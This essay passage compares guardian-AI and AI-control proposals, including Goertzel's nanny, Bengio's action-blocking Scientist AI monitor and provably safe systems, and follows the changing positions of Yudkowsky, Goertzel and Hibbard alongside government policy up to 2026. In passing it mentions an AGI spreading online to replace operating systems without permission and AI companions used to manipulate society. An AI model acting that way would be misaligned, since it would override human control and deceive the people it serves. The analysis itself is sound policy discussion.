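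Regulators may also come to depend on machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a concern about APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors. As doctors trust it more, they may follow its advice automatically and find it harder to challenge, until the program in effect makes the decisions. Officials have another reason to follow such advice, since it protects them from blame. An agency that uses AI to judge designs too complex for its staff could gradually hand over its authority to the AI, even if no one had proposed an AI nanny.

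Hibbard intended something like this to happen at the singularity. The machines that were to take over enforcement from governments would be far more intelligent than Goertzel's nanny and would have no date for stepping down, so his plan could eventually concentrate power even more. Its advantage is that people would have years of elections, court cases and inspections to find mistakes before the handover, whereas with the nanny they would have to find them before the launch.

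## How the authors and governments changed course, 2013–2026

By 2023, Yudkowsky and Goertzel had nearly swapped positions on restricting AI. In 2001, Yudkowsky had called a worldwide ban impossible, but he now wanted governments to enforce one, with air strikes if necessary. Goertzel objected to a six-month pause, though he had once proposed a machine to hold AI back for up to 200 years. Hibbard changed his mind least, but he came to expect intelligent machines much sooner.

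### Yudkowsky asks for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold and to be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the rules, even at the risk of war.

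One of his reasons was that AGI looked close. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he recalled that people had once thought AGI far off because computers could not recognise images or play Go. "But basically all that has fallen," he wrote, adding that people could now name only intangible barriers. The safety problem had also come to look harder. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky was increasingly struck by how difficult it was to define friendliness to humans and to preserve it in a machine that improves itself. In *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

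The way companies build AI also undermined Yudkowsky's earlier hopes. In 2001 he had relied on brilliant programmers who would understand their machine and explain morality to it. Companies instead train huge networks whose inner workings they largely cannot interpret. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, predict that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*).

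His 2001 arithmetic put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent without a ban and 85.5 per cent with one. If the risk without a ban is instead 95 per cent, the same weak ban becomes the safer choice. He could therefore reverse his position without becoming more hopeful about governments.

A ban also looks more practical than it did. Yudkowsky had expected cheap computers to put AI within reach of a lone hacker, but the leading models turned out to need data centres full of chips that very few factories can make. Hibbard had been right about this. As training methods improve, however, AI could again come within a lone hacker's reach. The book therefore proposes forbidding anyone to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. This restriction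 is close to Joy's limit on the pursuit of knowledge. It would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because a new algorithm may be short enough to send by email.

Yudkowsky once dismissed relinquishment because humanity was too divided to be a "we". He now argues that countries need not be friends to keep a treaty, since whoever wins the race would die with everyone else. This gives a reason to keep a treaty only to leaders who believe him. A president who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects the winner to dominate the world may still want to race.

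Goertzel replied to the book in October 2025 with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He granted that nobody can rule out extinction but called the leap to near-certainty "a tremendous failure of imagination". He also recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company in 2000 to urge it to slow down, and on the same visit had shown him a programming language that Yudkowsky was developing to build AGI himself.

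MIRI has since given up that ambition. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that its reviewer, while handing out grants in 2024, asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Yudkowsky has suggested using the time gained from a halt to make people more intelligent so they can solve the safety problem. Hibbard had earlier called genetically enhanced intelligence the greatest danger facing humanity.

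### Hibbard's armies of lawyers

In an early 2015 interview with Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard said he still considered the largest risks to be political. In 2001 he had allowed about a century for human-level AI, but he now generally deferred to Kurzweil's forecast that it would arrive by 2029. He was modest about forecasting because he had lost a 1983 bet that a computer would beat the world Go champion by 2013. A computer beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

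He thought regulation would become inevitable as the public learned about AI. Americans need a licence for explosives, and he found it absurd to require that while letting anyone develop superhuman AI. But he had become much more worried about what the rules would look like. The American banking law of 1933 was 37 pages long, but the 2010 law was 848 pages because the businesses it covered had hired lawyers to lighten the burden. He expected AI companies to do the same with help from the systems being regulated, which would be better at complex details than any official.

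This is a good objection to Hibbard's own 2003 draft rule. The rule was short, but it let inspectors exempt "mundane" applications case by case, and lawyers could have argued over every exemption. The EU's AI Act is far longer, with 113 articles and 13 annexes. As in 2002, Hibbard's remedy was a public that understood the issue and protected its own interests, the way it had with car safety.

His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* opens with an "Omniscience AI" that has a detailed model of human society and aims to maximise profit. It would run on large servers and reach people through electronic companions they carry. At a conference on AI safety in January 2015, he found plenty of concern about technical failures and unemployment but little about the AI's owners using such companions to manipulate society. He thought people would welcome these companions, making them hard to prohibit,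 so he wanted the public to demand rules about the goals they served. This now looks like one of his better warnings, as companies have since sold chatbots as companions to millions of people.

His long-term view of democracy was bleaker. Human intelligence varies within a fairly narrow range, but he expected the intelligence of machines to vary as widely as the size of ships or buildings. Ordinary people would not even be able to learn the languages of the most intelligent minds, so they might effectively lose their direct say in public policy. He hoped that machines would instead count everyone's values when they made decisions.

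That makes the weights extremely important. Hibbard suggested that a machine might give some people's values more weight, for example to reward AI developers. If 10,000 developers each counted as much as a million other people, together they would outweigh the rest of humanity. This is hard to reconcile with his 2005 argument for equality. He admitted that the connection between his book's mathematics and its politics was weak.

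### Goertzel against the pause

In *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) argued that language models could not become AGI, so pausing their development would give up their benefits without preventing the danger. He doubted that a pause would lead companies to prepare for lost jobs. He also expected China to continue development, as he had in 2011 when he rejected a ban on dangerous technologies. He weighed the risks against the diseases of ageing, which kill about 130,000 people a day and which a superhuman AGI might largely prevent.

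Part of Goertzel's case against a pause has held up poorly. He thought language models had strong limits in "sustained chains of careful original reasoning". In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The deaths that a delay might cause are a serious objection to it, but not a conclusive one. A one-year delay might lead to about 47 million deaths, or about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. Judged by deaths alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. Goertzel doubted that a pause would lower the risk at all.

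Goertzel had come to fear the people who would restrain AGI. In 2025 he wrote that halting AGI was "next to impossible by this point" and that frightening the public would either drive the work underground or let a small elite capture the regulators. He also gave an interview titled *Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good*. He wants AGI to run on many computers with no central owner or regulator, and he leads companies that build such networks.

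In his 2015 review of Bostrom, Ben Goertzel warned against asking what one would do as an all-powerful world dictator. He noted that President Obama had been unable to close even the Guantanamo prison, and that nobody had the power to make every government and company slow down. The warning also applies to his own AI nanny proposal, which answered that kind of question.

Goertzel had also changed his mind about whether machines keep their values. He had argued for a guardian that hardly changes largely because he doubted that a self-rewriting machine would stay good to humans. In 2026 he told Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that an AGI that starts out compassionate and has the right architecture will probably stay compassionate as it improves itself. If he is right, a guardian is much less necessary. But he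 had not shown that an AGI with bad values would become good, so the outcome still depends on who builds the first one.

Shapira asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that could speed up or slow down everyone's AI research. Goertzel said he would speed it up, because he expected his own group to finish first either way. His reason doesn't apply to anyone who doubts that his group would finish first. Goertzel also called a democratic world government that sets the pace of AI a pleasant idea for science fiction.

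Goertzel has not entirely given up on a guardian. He thinks the most dangerous period will fall between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when rival governments might each push their machines to improve faster than the others'. In *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, a 2025 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, he hoped that the first AGI would lead the way through this period by designing secure computer systems for the whole world. Governments would adopt these systems much as they adopt arms control treaties, and the AGI would supply the technology to monitor compliance. He also mentioned a version he called science fictional, in which the AGI spreads through the Internet and replaces everyone's operating system without permission.

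The first version has less power than the nanny, because governments could refuse it. It would also leave people very little time to decide what kind of future they wanted, and the nanny's main purpose was to give them that time. The nanny could hold back superintelligence for 200 years, whereas Goertzel now expects it one to three years after AGI, with the delay coming mainly from the AGI's caution about changing itself.

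### Guardians with smaller jobs

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, explained why people keep proposing guardian AIs. Most safety research is local, meaning that it makes one AI safe but does nothing about those built by other laboratories. A global solution has to deal with every AI on Earth. They found four kinds of global solution: banning AI, having the first AI prevent all others, having many AIs police one another, and merging people with AI.

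They also divided the nanny into four levels of intelligence. The simplest is a surveillance system that enforces a ban on self-improving machines. The second is a large international AI that relies on stored knowledge, the third is "AI police" made up of many narrow programs, and the fourth is Goertzel's nanny. They preferred a weaker nanny than Goertzel's, one that could control research while people could still control it. They suggested building it from opaque neural networks to make self-improvement difficult. This is weaker protection than they thought, because a network can write software and help train a successor without understanding its own workings. Goertzel said in 2025 that AI was already cutting some of his five-day programming jobs to one day.

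Their best point was about how a nanny AI would come to power. If an American AI shut down a Chinese laboratory, China could treat it as an act of war, and might attack as soon as it learned of the plan. They concluded that a nanny AI might need a world government first, which they thought unlikely without a terrible accident, such as an AI-driven computer virus crashing hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power stations.

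Bostrom examined the surveillance half of the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also from 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, and argued that if one of them is a technology that lets almost anyone destroy civilisation, ordinary policing will fail. He described a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide how to respond. He did not recommend building it immediately, and he recognised that a tyrant could misuse it. Unlike Goertzel's nanny, this system leaves the decisions to humans, but it gives people no more privacy.

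Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023), wanted to build safeguards into the equipment instead. If terrorists used an AGI to design a virus, the machine that makes DNA would not run without a mathematical proof that the product was safe, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not fly. No single machine would rule, but someone would have to define a safe virus or a safe flight precisely enough to prove anything about it, and the nanny AI's goals would be just as hard to define.

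Goertzel likes the idea but thinks it would take far too much computing power for now. A language model he designed to resist one kind of attack would run at about half the usual speed. Encryption that lets a computer process data without being able to read it slows the work several hundredfold, so a one-day job might take most of a year. He had titled a May 2024 post *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. The British research agency ARIA was more optimistic and planned to spend £10 million to £50 million over three years on a related approach, according to *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*.

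In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural-network research, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. Placed between another AI and the outside world, it would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The choice of limit matters because some harmful actions would still get through. If the limit is one in 10,000 and an AI takes a million actions that each fall just below it, about 100 will do harm.

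| Guardian | What it covers | What it can do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI nanny (2011) | Dangerous technology everywhere | Watch everyone and intervene with robots | Probably nobody until it steps down |
| AI police (2019) | Self-improving AIs everywhere | Find and stop them | Whoever runs the network |
| Bostrom's surveillance (2019) | Everyone's behaviour | Alert human officers | The officers and their government |
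| Provably safe systems (2023) | Equipment built to the standard | Refuse to operate without a proof | Whoever sets the standard |
| Bengio's Scientist AI (2025) | One AI at a time | Block an action | The company that runs the AI |
| Goertzel's first AGI (2025) | Computer systems worldwide | Design secure systems and monitor their use | Governments, if it asks them first |

Bengio's design is the least likely to become tyrannical, but it also does the least of what a guardian AI was meant to do. Companies can leave it out, so it protects the world only if governments or customers insist on it.

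### What governments had done by December 2026

The United States has the most important AI companies and relies heavily on voluntary promises. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* treats the resulting system as licensing in practice.

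This gives officials some of the power over releases that Hibbard wanted for them, but without the public rules. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework. Outsiders, including voters, therefore cannot tell whether the tests measure anything useful or whether officials apply them fairly.

On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that month, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to hire the auditors a month before the deadline for deciding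 what the auditors should check. The accord's title is misleading because, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, a separate order told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without changing the legal definition.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will pursue this through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. A week before his speech, the UN secretary-general had asked countries to develop a global framework within a year. Six countries and ten companies had signed a Paris declaration earlier in November, but it sets no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

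### How the political predictions fared

Hibbard predicted in 2003 that frightened voters would demand action once machines seemed intelligent. The fear did spread. People who heard that Goertzel was building AGI had once just told him it was impossible, but by 2015 he found that they were likely to ask whether it would kill everybody.

That is only an anecdote, and it is even less clear that public fear produced the policy. Voters worried about AI would have reason to want the June controls, but export controls are a national-security tool, and officials could have acted for other reasons. Congress has not turned the federal commitments into binding law, though California and other states have passed laws. The public has not demanded the rule Hibbard considered essential, that machines value everyone's happiness.

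Yudkowsky's prediction that such rules would be unworkable has held up in one respect. He expected politicians to favour comforting words like "absolute", and an inspector could not test a model against a rule like "Humans must always keep control", however reasonable the aim. He also doubted that officials could recognise a safe design. Under most recent laws they don't have to. Companies must write safety plans and regulators check whether they follow them, so a company could comply fully and still build a system nobody can control.

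But regulation has been more workable than Yudkowsky expected. Governments have delayed particular models, and the leading companies have signed agreements instead of working in secret. These rules are mild, so they are weak evidence of what companies would do under a strict ban. Hibbard's prediction has held up better overall, because he thought it politically impossible to leave AI unregulated, and governments have intervened. Yudkowsky's treaty can work only if he was wrong about governments in 2001, and nobody can know that until governments try to enforce one.

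Goertzel now says that people in power began to take AGI seriously when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. That makes the release a candidate for the "AGI Sputnik" that he and Pitt had written about. California passed its law less than three years later. If a treaty on superintelligence followed ChatGPT by as long as the Outer Space Treaty followed Sputnik, it would arrive in early 2032, about three years after Goertzel and Kurzweil expect human-level AGI.
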